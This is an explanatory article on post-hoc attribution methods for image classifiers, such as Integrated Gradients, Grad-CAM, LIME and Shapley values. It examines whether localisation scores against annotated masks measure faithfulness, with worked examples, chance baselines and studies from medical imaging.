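# Do Post-Hoc Explanations Stay Faithful as Neural Networks Grow, and How Can Their Quality Be Judged Without Annotated Regions?

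## What does a post-hoc explanation say about a network?

A neural network that classifies images turns a grid of pixel values into a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes these scores using millions or billions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular chest X-ray was classified as "pneumonia". Engineers train the network without regard to explaining it. To produce a post-hoc explanation, someone then runs a separate procedure on the finished network to try to work out which parts of an input, or which internal parts of the network, produced an output. The alternative is a model that people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree.

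Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, list uses of post-hoc explanations in neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics and medicine. Researchers in those fields usually want to use the network to learn about what it models, such as a disease or a particle. Whether an explanation can support such conclusions depends on what the procedure computes, and the procedures differ more than their similar heatmaps suggest.

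### Attributions and baselines

Most post-hoc explanations are attributions. An attribution assigns each input feature or internal part of the network a number for how much it contributed to an output. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over its pixels. Here, $f(x)$ denotes the score of one chosen class, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ denote the features of the input $x$.

A feature's contribution has to be measured against a baseline $x'$, the value that stands for an absent feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues for this on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. It suggests a black image as the baseline for object recognition and an all-zero vector for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other choices, including the average input, a blurred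 copy of the image and real examples from the training data.

Even with a baseline, the output doesn't determine the list of contributions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that there are $n$ unknown contributions and only one output, so infinitely many lists fit. Each method produces one of them by adding its own assumption about what a contribution is.

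### Changing a feature slightly

The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

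$$w_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives of the score with respect to every pixel. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels. A bright spot on the map therefore marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot if every other pixel stayed fixed. Because the map uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the change would raise or lower the score.

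A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, yet setting $x$ back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

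$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the line. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

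This is an example of a general property called completeness, which means that the attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. At each small step along the line, the change in output is the sum of every feature's slope times that feature's own movement, and the method adds up these contributions separately for each feature. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey note that any other smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same total with different shares. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero when the baseline is black, whatever the network does with it. This is a drawback for finding a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung and looks dark on an X-ray.

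### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a grid of activations, its feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, on the reasoning that this layer combines high-level content with some remaining information about position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. The method first gives each map a weight, the average derivative of the class score with respect to that map's activations:

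$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps with those weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The result shows where in the image the feature maps that favour the class are active. It is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe), and software stretches it to the size of the image. The last step prevents it from showing evidence against the class. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and have no final convolutional layer. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) therefore apply the method to a normalisation layer at the end of the transformer and rearrange the patches into a grid.

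### Taking features away

Occlusion is the most direct way to find out what a network loses without part of its input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of a patch $p$ is the fall in output when the baseline replaces it:

$$a_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

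In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top label became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball.

Feature permutation replaces part of an image with the same part of other images, which serves as the baseline. Cedro and Chlebus divide each 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They shuffle one patch position at a time across a batch of images and score the patch by the resulting change, averaged over repeats. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) classes permutation importance as a global measure, which ranks features over a dataset rather than for a specific input, so a permutation heatmap for a single X-ray should be interpreted with some care.

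Removing one feature at a time misses features that can substitute for each other. If the network can recognise a dog from either eye alone, covering one eye changes nothing, so both eyes score zero. LIME and the Shapley methods deal with this by removing features in combinations.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For an image, the procedure first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. It generates many random masks $z'$, each of which keeps some superpixels and greys out the rest, and runs the network on every masked image $z$. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the results, choosing the coefficients that minimise

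$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance between images and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off for masked images far from the original. The coefficients are the attributions, and a cap on how many may differ from zero keeps the explanation short. LIME thus gives a linear summary of how the network responds to the presence and absence of parts near one input. Where the response isn't roughly linear, no coefficients will describe it well. Some behaviour is out of reach altogether: Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain.

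The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. One simple choice, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley, keeps the features in $S$ at their own values and sets the rest to the baseline. Now add the features one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. With $N$ for the full set of features, that average is

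$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution that meets three conditions. The attributions and a constant must sum to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature must not lose credit when the model changes so that its contribution stays the same or grows in every combination. They also showed that LIME's regression returns exactly these values under one particular weighting of the masks. But the proof takes $v$ as given, and Sarpong and Commey stress that different choices of $v$ produce different Shapley values whenever features are correlated. Computing the values exactly requires the output for all $2^n$ subsets, which is infeasible for 196 patches, so researchers approximate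 them.

GradientSHAP is a cheap approximation for neural networks. It draws a random baseline $b$ from a set of reference inputs, picks a random point on the line from $b$ to $x$, and averages over many draws:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\left((x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Cedro and Chlebus also add random noise to the input. Without noise, GradientSHAP's attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows this for expected gradients, the construction behind GradientSHAP. Despite its name, GradientSHAP is therefore Integrated Gradients averaged over baselines, and it matches Integrated Gradients rather than the Shapley value where the two differ.

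### A worked example

Take a toy model with four features,

$$f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

with the input $(1,1,1,1)$ and a baseline of zeros. The output is 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers it by 0.2, and does so whichever other features are present, so occlusion and the Shapley value both give 0.2. LIME's regression recovers the coefficient 0.2 exactly, provided it may use all four features. Integrated Gradients multiplies a constant slope of 0.2 by a distance of 1. All of them return $(0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4)$.

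The gradient gives the same list, but only because each feature is one unit from its baseline. At $x_1 = 2$, the gradient would still be 0.2, while removing the feature would lower the output by 0.4. The methods' agreement also depends on their shared baseline. If half the reference inputs were all zeros and half all ones, GradientSHAP and feature permutation would halve each number, because they would measure the distance from an average input.

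Add a product term, $0.6\,x_1x_2$, and the output rises to 1.6. With the zero baseline again:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| LIME, all 16 masks weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

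Removing $x_1$ eliminates the product term, so occlusion attributes the full 0.6 to $x_1$, and does the same for $x_2$. For Integrated Gradients, the slope in $x_1$ is $0.2 + 0.6\alpha$, which averages to 0.5. The Shapley value is also 0.5, because $x_1$ adds 0.2 in the half of the orders where it comes before $x_2$ and 0.8 in the half where it comes after. LIME's coefficients depend on its kernel. With equal weights they match the Shapley values here, with a constant term of −0.15. As the kernel narrows around the original input, the coefficient of $x_1$ approaches 0.8, the value occlusion gives.

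None of the methods is wrong. Deleting $x_1$ does lower the output by 0.8, and 0.5 is a reasonable share of the output to credit to it. Even the two methods that split the product evenly disagree elsewhere. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives half to each input. They call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline matters just as much. With a baseline of $(1,0,0,0)$ in the toy model, $x_1$ gets no credit and $x_2$ gets 0.9.

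Real networks contain many such interactions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A difference between two methods' heatmaps may therefore reveal little about the network.

### Faithful, plausible, and right about the world

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did on a given input. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what people would point to. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two. In their example, a second program learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will be plausible, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be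 the worst kind when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every explanation would be false.

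They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's judgements of explanations or labels that people supplied. People who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. That seems right for any large network, and it counts against testing faithfulness with a region that someone marked on an image. They also want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and will always fail on some input.

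Their definition does not fully specify what counts as "what the model did". Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement, so it can be faithful to a network's input-output behaviour and carry no information about the internal steps that produce it. Grad-CAM depends on the activations of one internal layer, so its maps for two such networks may differ.

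An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were valuable because they faithfully showed that the model was identifying wolves by the snow, which has no bearing on what makes an animal a wolf.

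Oh and Jin discuss a similar medical case, in which networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted some regions unrelated to disease, including the laterality markers that label left and right. To test whether the networks relied on these markers, researchers swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's images. This changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the networks did rely on them. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps showed the markers in the same way as cloudy lung tissue, so recognizing that the markers were spurious required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

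Oh and Jin argue that even a model that predicts perfectly would not close this gap. They imagine two models that both predict a disease perfectly, one through steps that mirror the disease process and one through different steps. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations, so reliability and faithfulness together can't identify the model whose structure is right. In their view, an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the disease if outside theory or evidence supports it, but establishing the hypothesis takes further work on the disease itself.

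*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a more favourable view of post-hoc explanations, comparing them to the idealised models common in science. Such models yield understanding despite their simplifications, as long as users keep track of where the models depart from the truth. This is a good reply to the complaint that explanations are only approximate, but it doesn't address Oh and Jin's argument, which applies even to an explanation with no approximation error.

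A heatmap centred on the lung is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It may faithfully show how a sound model works, or it may look plausible while hiding the model's reliance on a marker in the corner. Most large datasets have no marked regions to compare it with, and such a comparison would test plausibility, not faithfulness. So what does the quality of an explanation mean without marked regions, and does that quality change with model scale, the number of parameters or layers in a network? Comparing a small network's score with a large one's may not settle the second question, because *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found that a network's inner mechanisms change the highest and lowest values that a common faithfulness score can reach.

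## What does it show when an explanation falls inside an annotated region?

Some image datasets come with ground-truth masks, regions that people marked as containing the object or sign of disease that the label names. For example, a radiologist might outline a tumour. A localisation measure scores how much of an attribution falls inside such a mask. Because the mask shows where a person saw the object, treating the score as evidence of faithfulness assumes that the network used the same region, and this assumption often fails. Researchers still often treat the scores this way. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), for instance, lists several localisation measures as measures of "fidelity", alongside tests that alter the image and record the change in output.

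### The measures

Let $R(p)$ be the attribution at pixel $p$, $G$ the set of pixels in the mask, and $\Omega$ the set of all pixels in the image.

The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, uses only the pixel with the highest attribution. An image is a hit if that pixel lies in $G$ and a miss if it doesn't:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

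The paper computes this for each object category and averages the results. It also widens every marked region by 15 pixels, to be fair to methods that produce very coarse maps. A map can score well without covering the whole object.

*Score-CAM* (2019) replaced the single pixel with the whole map. Its energy-based pointing game is the share of all attribution that falls inside the object's bounding box, a rectangle around the object:

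$$\frac{\sum_{p \in G} R(p)}{\sum_{p \in \Omega} R(p)}$$

Relevance Mass Accuracy is the same ratio with a pixel-level mask in place of the box. It comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark of computer-generated scenes in which each question determines which objects matter. The ratio makes sense only for maps without negative values, since values of opposite sign would cancel in the sums. Programs therefore convert signed maps first, for example by setting negative values to zero or taking absolute values. There is no agreed conversion, and the benchmark tests ten and reports the best-scoring one for each explanation method.

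The same benchmark introduced Relevance Rank Accuracy (RRA), which depends only on the order of the pixels. If the mask contains $K$ pixels, let $P_K$ be the $K$ pixels with the highest attributions. Then

$$\text{RRA} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) needs a region instead of a map of numbers, so a program keeps the pixels above some threshold. With $B$ for the pixels that remain,

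$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|}$$

Whether an explanation falls inside an annotated region depends on the threshold applied to the map. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tests 19 thresholds and keeps the best one for each method, while *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) cuts every map at half its maximum.

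Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP), which Cedro and Chlebus proposed, keeps the sign. It splits the map into a positive part $R^+(p) = \max(R(p), 0)$ and a negative part $R^-(p) = \max(-R(p), 0)$, and averages two precisions:

$$P_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \Omega} R^+(p) + \varepsilon}, \qquad P_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \Omega \setminus G} R^-(p)}{\sum_{p \in \Omega} R^-(p) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{DPP} = \frac{P_{\text{pos}} + P_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

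The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. DPP is high when the evidence for the class lies inside the mask and the evidence against the class lies outside.

A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. In a 16-cell image with a 4-cell mask, the cells inside the mask have attributions 3, 2, 1 and −1. Outside the mask, one cell has 4, three have −1, and the other eight have 0. The positive mass is therefore 6 inside and 4 outside, and the negative mass is 1 inside and 3 outside.

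| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | the highest value, 4, is outside the mask | miss |
| IoU, cut at half the maximum | cells of 2 or more: two inside, one outside; 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Mass accuracy, absolute values | (6 + 1)/14 | 0.50 |
| Mass accuracy, negatives set to zero | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| DPP | (6/10 + 3/4)/2 = (0.60 + 0.75)/2 | 0.675 |
| RRA | three of the top four cells are inside | 0.75 |

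One strong cell outside the mask is enough to make an explanation fail the pointing game, but it barely affects RRA. Changing only the conversion lowers mass accuracy from 0.60 to 0.50.

### What an uninformative map would score

Interpreting these scores requires knowing what a map unrelated to the mask would score. Suppose the mask covers a fraction $m$ of the image and the attributions are unrelated to it. On average, a fraction $m$ of the positive mass lands inside the mask, so mass accuracy is about $m$. For RRA, each of the top $K$ pixels has a chance $m$ of lying in the mask, so the expected score is about $mK/K = m$. The pointing game's chance level is also $m$, or a little more with the 15-pixel margin.

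IoU depends on how much of the image survives the threshold. If the surviving region covers a fraction $q$ and has nothing to do with the mask, the overlap is about $qm$ and the union about $q + m - qm$, so

$$\text{IoU} \approx \frac{qm}{q + m - qm}$$

This grows with $q$ and reaches $m$ when the region is the whole image, which is a high score for large objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared ten ways of computing a heatmap on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs in which the boxes covered 44.4% of the image on average. The best IoU of the ten was 42.75%, so highlighting every pixel would have scored higher than all ten. They also note that a diffuse map overlaps a large box better than a concentrated one does. Their own method ranked near the bottom on IoU over the full set but first on objects covering less than a tenth of the image.

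For DPP, the answer depends on whether the method produces negative values. With a signed map, a fraction $m$ of the positive mass falls inside the mask and a fraction $1 - m$ of the negative mass falls outside, so

$$\text{DPP} \approx \frac{m + (1 - m)}{2} = 0.5$$

whatever the size of the mask. A method such as Grad-CAM produces only positive values. Every $R^-(p)$ is then zero, $P_{\text{neg}}$ is $0/\varepsilon = 0$, and

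$$\text{DPP} \approx \frac{m + 0}{2} = \frac{m}{2}$$

with a maximum of 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus give the baseline for positive-only maps as 0. That is the lowest possible score, which a map gets by placing nothing at all inside the mask, and an unrelated map will usually do better. Their masks cover on average 18.1%, 29.7% and 1.4% of the image in three datasets, so chance is about 0.09, 0.15 and 0.007. The lowest Grad-CAM scores they report for the three are 0.097, 0.155 and 0.007, clearly above 0 in two of the datasets but close to chance in all of them.

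DPP is also uninformative when the mask contains the same share of the positive mass as of the negative mass. If that share is $a$, the two precisions are $a$ and $1 - a$, so DPP is 0.5 for every value of $a$. A map that lies entirely on the object, with positive and negative pixels mixed together, therefore gets the same score as noise. When a method's values change sign from pixel to pixel, a DPP of 0.5 doesn't show that the map missed the object, and it should be read together with RRA or mass accuracy.

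Because most of these chance levels depend on $m$, raw scores from datasets with different masks aren't comparable. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the energy-based score by $m$ to get what they call lift. A lift of 1 matches chance. Grad-CAM put a median of 71.2% of its mass inside the boxes on PASCAL VOC and only 3.4% inside the tumours on BRISC, a set of brain MRI slices. The lifts were 1.53 and 1.65, so it did slightly better on the tumours relative to chance. Lift still doesn't make large and small objects fully comparable, because it can't exceed $1/m$, which is about 2.25 for an object that covers 44.4% of the image.

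Chance is also too low a bar for photographs, because people tend to put the subject in the middle. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) found that the distances between objects' centres and the image centre follow a normal distribution. A map that favours the centre will therefore beat $m$ without any information from a network. In the paper that introduced the pointing game, always pointing at the image centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, a set of more crowded scenes. Gradient maps scored between 76.0% and 79.3% on the first set, which is much less impressive next to 69.5% than next to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, scored 68.1% with one of the networks and so lost to the centre point. On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one other category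 in the picture, the centre's score fell to 42.6%. For measures that need a whole map, *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) uses a smooth bump in the middle of the image:

$$C_{i,j} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i - c)^2 + (j - c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is the centre coordinate and $\sigma$ is a quarter of the image's width. Any study that reports localisation on photographs should report this baseline too.

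The coarseness of a map can also raise or lower its score. Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit in the pointing game if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies in the mask. In a LIME map, the top superpixel can contain thousands of tied pixels. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, most of LIME's advantage disappeared.

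Small targets create the opposite problem. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that a map with one value per cell can't locate anything within a cell, and argue from geometry that a target needs to cover about four cells for the peak to land in it reliably. Pituitary tumours in BRISC cover 1.41% of the image, which is 0.9 of a cell on the 8-by-8 grid of the network's last layer. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside them 1.3% of the time. When the researchers added a 30-by-30 layer to their own method, its hit rate on these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7% with the same network, so the low scores had come at least partly from the coarse grid.

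### The assumption behind the scores

Suppose now that a map scores well above all of these baselines. To treat the score as a measure of faithfulness, one has to assume that the network relies on the marked region and on little else. Under that assumption a faithful map must fall inside the mask, and a map that falls elsewhere must be wrong. If the assumption fails, the score can be wrong about the map in either direction:

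| The network relies on | The map is | The map highlights | Score | Right about the map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the marked region | faithful | the marked region | high | yes |
| the marked region | unfaithful | something else | low | yes |
| something else | faithful | something else | low | no |
| something else | unfaithful | the marked region | high | no |

The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow belongs in the lower half of the table. A map that highlights the snow would score close to zero against an outline of the animal, while one that highlights the animal would score close to 1 and hide the defect. Scores in the upper half are less reliable than the table suggests, because an unfaithful map can still fall inside the mask. If a network recognises a dog by its ears and the map highlights its back, the map is wrong but still scores well.

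Someone who sees only the score can't tell which row applies. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) describes this as a general limitation of measuring attribution methods by experiment, because the results mix the method's performance with the model's. This is a serious problem when comparing models of different sizes. If a larger network's maps score lower than a smaller one's, the larger network may be using more of the background, or the explanation method may be describing the network less accurately. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) concludes that the score alone supports only a claim of plausibility.

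Nobody has a general figure for how often real networks fall in the lower half, but there are well-documented cases. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. It reports that tumours in a public dataset can be classified with high accuracy without any information about the tumour itself. This is probably because radiologists chose which slice of each scan to include, and their choices differed by tumour type. A network trained on such data may or may not look at the tumour, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

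The results on BRISC contain a possible example of the third row. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of brain tumour, covered similar areas of the image, yet the median lift of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and make it swell. The mask excludes this swelling, so if the network uses it, a faithful map will score lower for showing it. This could plausibly explain the gap, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues didn't test it by removing the swelling.

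There is stronger evidence that a map can localise well without depending much on the network's decision. Among the existing methods compared on BRISC, LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, did best at the pointing game, with 30.73%. Replacing the trained weights of the network's final classifying layer with random ones destroys its ability to tell the classes apart, but LayerCAM's maps hardly changed. Their rank correlation with the original maps was 0.92, against 0.33 for Grad-CAM. Most of what LayerCAM shows in this setting must therefore come from the image and the earlier layers. This test applied LayerCAM to the deepest layer, which isn't where it was meant to work best, so the result shouldn't be generalised to all uses of LayerCAM.

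### A training method that raised localisation

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared localisation and faithfulness directly. They trained two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, to tell three types of brain tumour apart, one in the ordinary way and the other with an extra loss term called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with masks drawn by radiologists.

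The extra term compares pairs of Grad-CAM maps and does not use the tumour masks. The program flips or crops a training image and computes the map of the result. It also computes the map of the original image and flips or crops that map in the same way. If the explanation follows the image, the two maps should match. The term is small when they are more similar to each other than to the maps of other images in the batch, and training minimises it together with the classification error.

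Akter and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, with no patient in both the training and the test data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five tests.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63 ± 1.91% | 94.87 ± 1.56% |
| Pointing game | 27.24 ± 3.76% | 36.02 ± 4.00% |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 11.17 ± 1.60% | 18.01 ± 2.70% |
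| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation scores rose substantially, and they rose for all three tumour types. The last three rows are perturbation tests, which restore or remove parts of the image in the order the map gives and track the class probability. Of these, insertion improved, deletion got worse, and IROF stayed the same. The results for meningiomas also conflicted, with insertion falling from 0.96 to 0.90 while IROF rose from 0.44 to 0.53.

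Anyone who measured only localisation would have reported that the extra term made the explanations much better. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gain in localisation shouldn't count as a gain in faithfulness. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that faithfulness stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are each 0.05, with standard deviations of about 0.07 across folds, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction. The perturbation tests also depend on details such as what replaces the removed pixels.

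The paper doesn't establish why the maps moved, either. The two versions are different networks, and the extra term may have led the second to rely more on the tumour, or may only have changed the shape of the Grad-CAM maps. Earlier work cited by Akter and colleagues showed that the dataset's non-tumour content reveals the tumour type, which makes the question especially hard to settle. In the most striking case, both networks classified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, while the pointing game stayed below 13% and mass accuracy below 6%. The networks may have used something else in the slice, but the tumours may also have been too small for Grad-CAM's grid, as they were in BRISC.

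The study is small, with one dataset, one network architecture and one explanation method. It used a single random seed, so the spread across folds reflects differences between patients, not between training runs. Some random crops kept as little as 8% of the image and may have cut out the tumour. Akter and colleagues didn't measure how consistent the maps became under flips and crops, which the extra term was designed to improve. They also don't report what share of the image the tumours cover, so readers can't convert the scores into lifts. If that share is near the 3.3% average in BRISC, the mass accuracy of 11% without the extra term was already well above chance.

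### Do localisation scores predict usefulness?

Localisation could still be worth measuring if maps with higher scores helped people more. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw a photograph with a ResNet-34 network's predicted label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that gives the class the highest score. The photographs came from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include many everyday objects, and from Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds.

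The team took the 150 unaltered photographs in each dataset that the network had classified correctly, and compared each heatmap's localisation scores with the accuracy of the people who had seen it. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a third measure, which counts a map as correct if a box drawn around its highlighted region has an IoU above 0.5 with the annotator's box. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between images. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often answered correctly when the heatmap had almost missed the object.

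Part of this weakness may come from the design. Some images had as few as two viewers for a given type of heatmap, so the accuracy for a single image is noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The annotators' boxes mark the true label, so the comparison had to leave out images the network got wrong. The remaining images, where the right answer was always "yes", aren't the ones that most need an explanation.

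The comparison between groups of participants doesn't have these problems, and it supports the same conclusion. One group saw heatmaps from a salient-object detector, a separate program that highlights the main object in a picture and does not use the classifier. On ImageNet, including images altered to fool the network, this group was right 72.06% of the time, compared with 72.58% for the Grad-CAM group and 72.44% for people who saw only the confidence score. These differences are too small to matter. People who saw three similar training images of the predicted class did best, at 76.08%. On dogs, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy to 56.67%, from 61.71% with the confidence score alone.

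The likely explanation is that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the network is correct, as Nguyen and colleagues observe. Such a map scores very well on a localisation measure, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether the bird is a lorikeet or a bee-eater, who already knows where the bird is. The study therefore removes a common reason for reporting localisation, namely that it indicates how much an explanation will help its users.

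### What localisation measures are good for

Localisation measures still have one clear technical advantage, because they use the same unaltered image and the same network as the prediction being explained. A perturbation test deletes or replaces pixels, and the network's response to a scan with grey patches may be poor evidence of how it responds to a normal scan. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues give their deletion results on MRI less weight for this reason, since diagnosis depends partly on the fine texture of the tissue.

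The better argument for annotated regions, though, is that they can test the network rather than the explanation if the map is already trusted. Once other evidence has shown that a map is faithful, only the first and third rows of the table remain, and the score distinguishes between them. If the target is large enough for the map to resolve, a low score then means the network relies on something outside the marked region. Averaging these scores over a validation set can identify a classifier that reaches high accuracy by relying on the background, which accuracy alone would not show.

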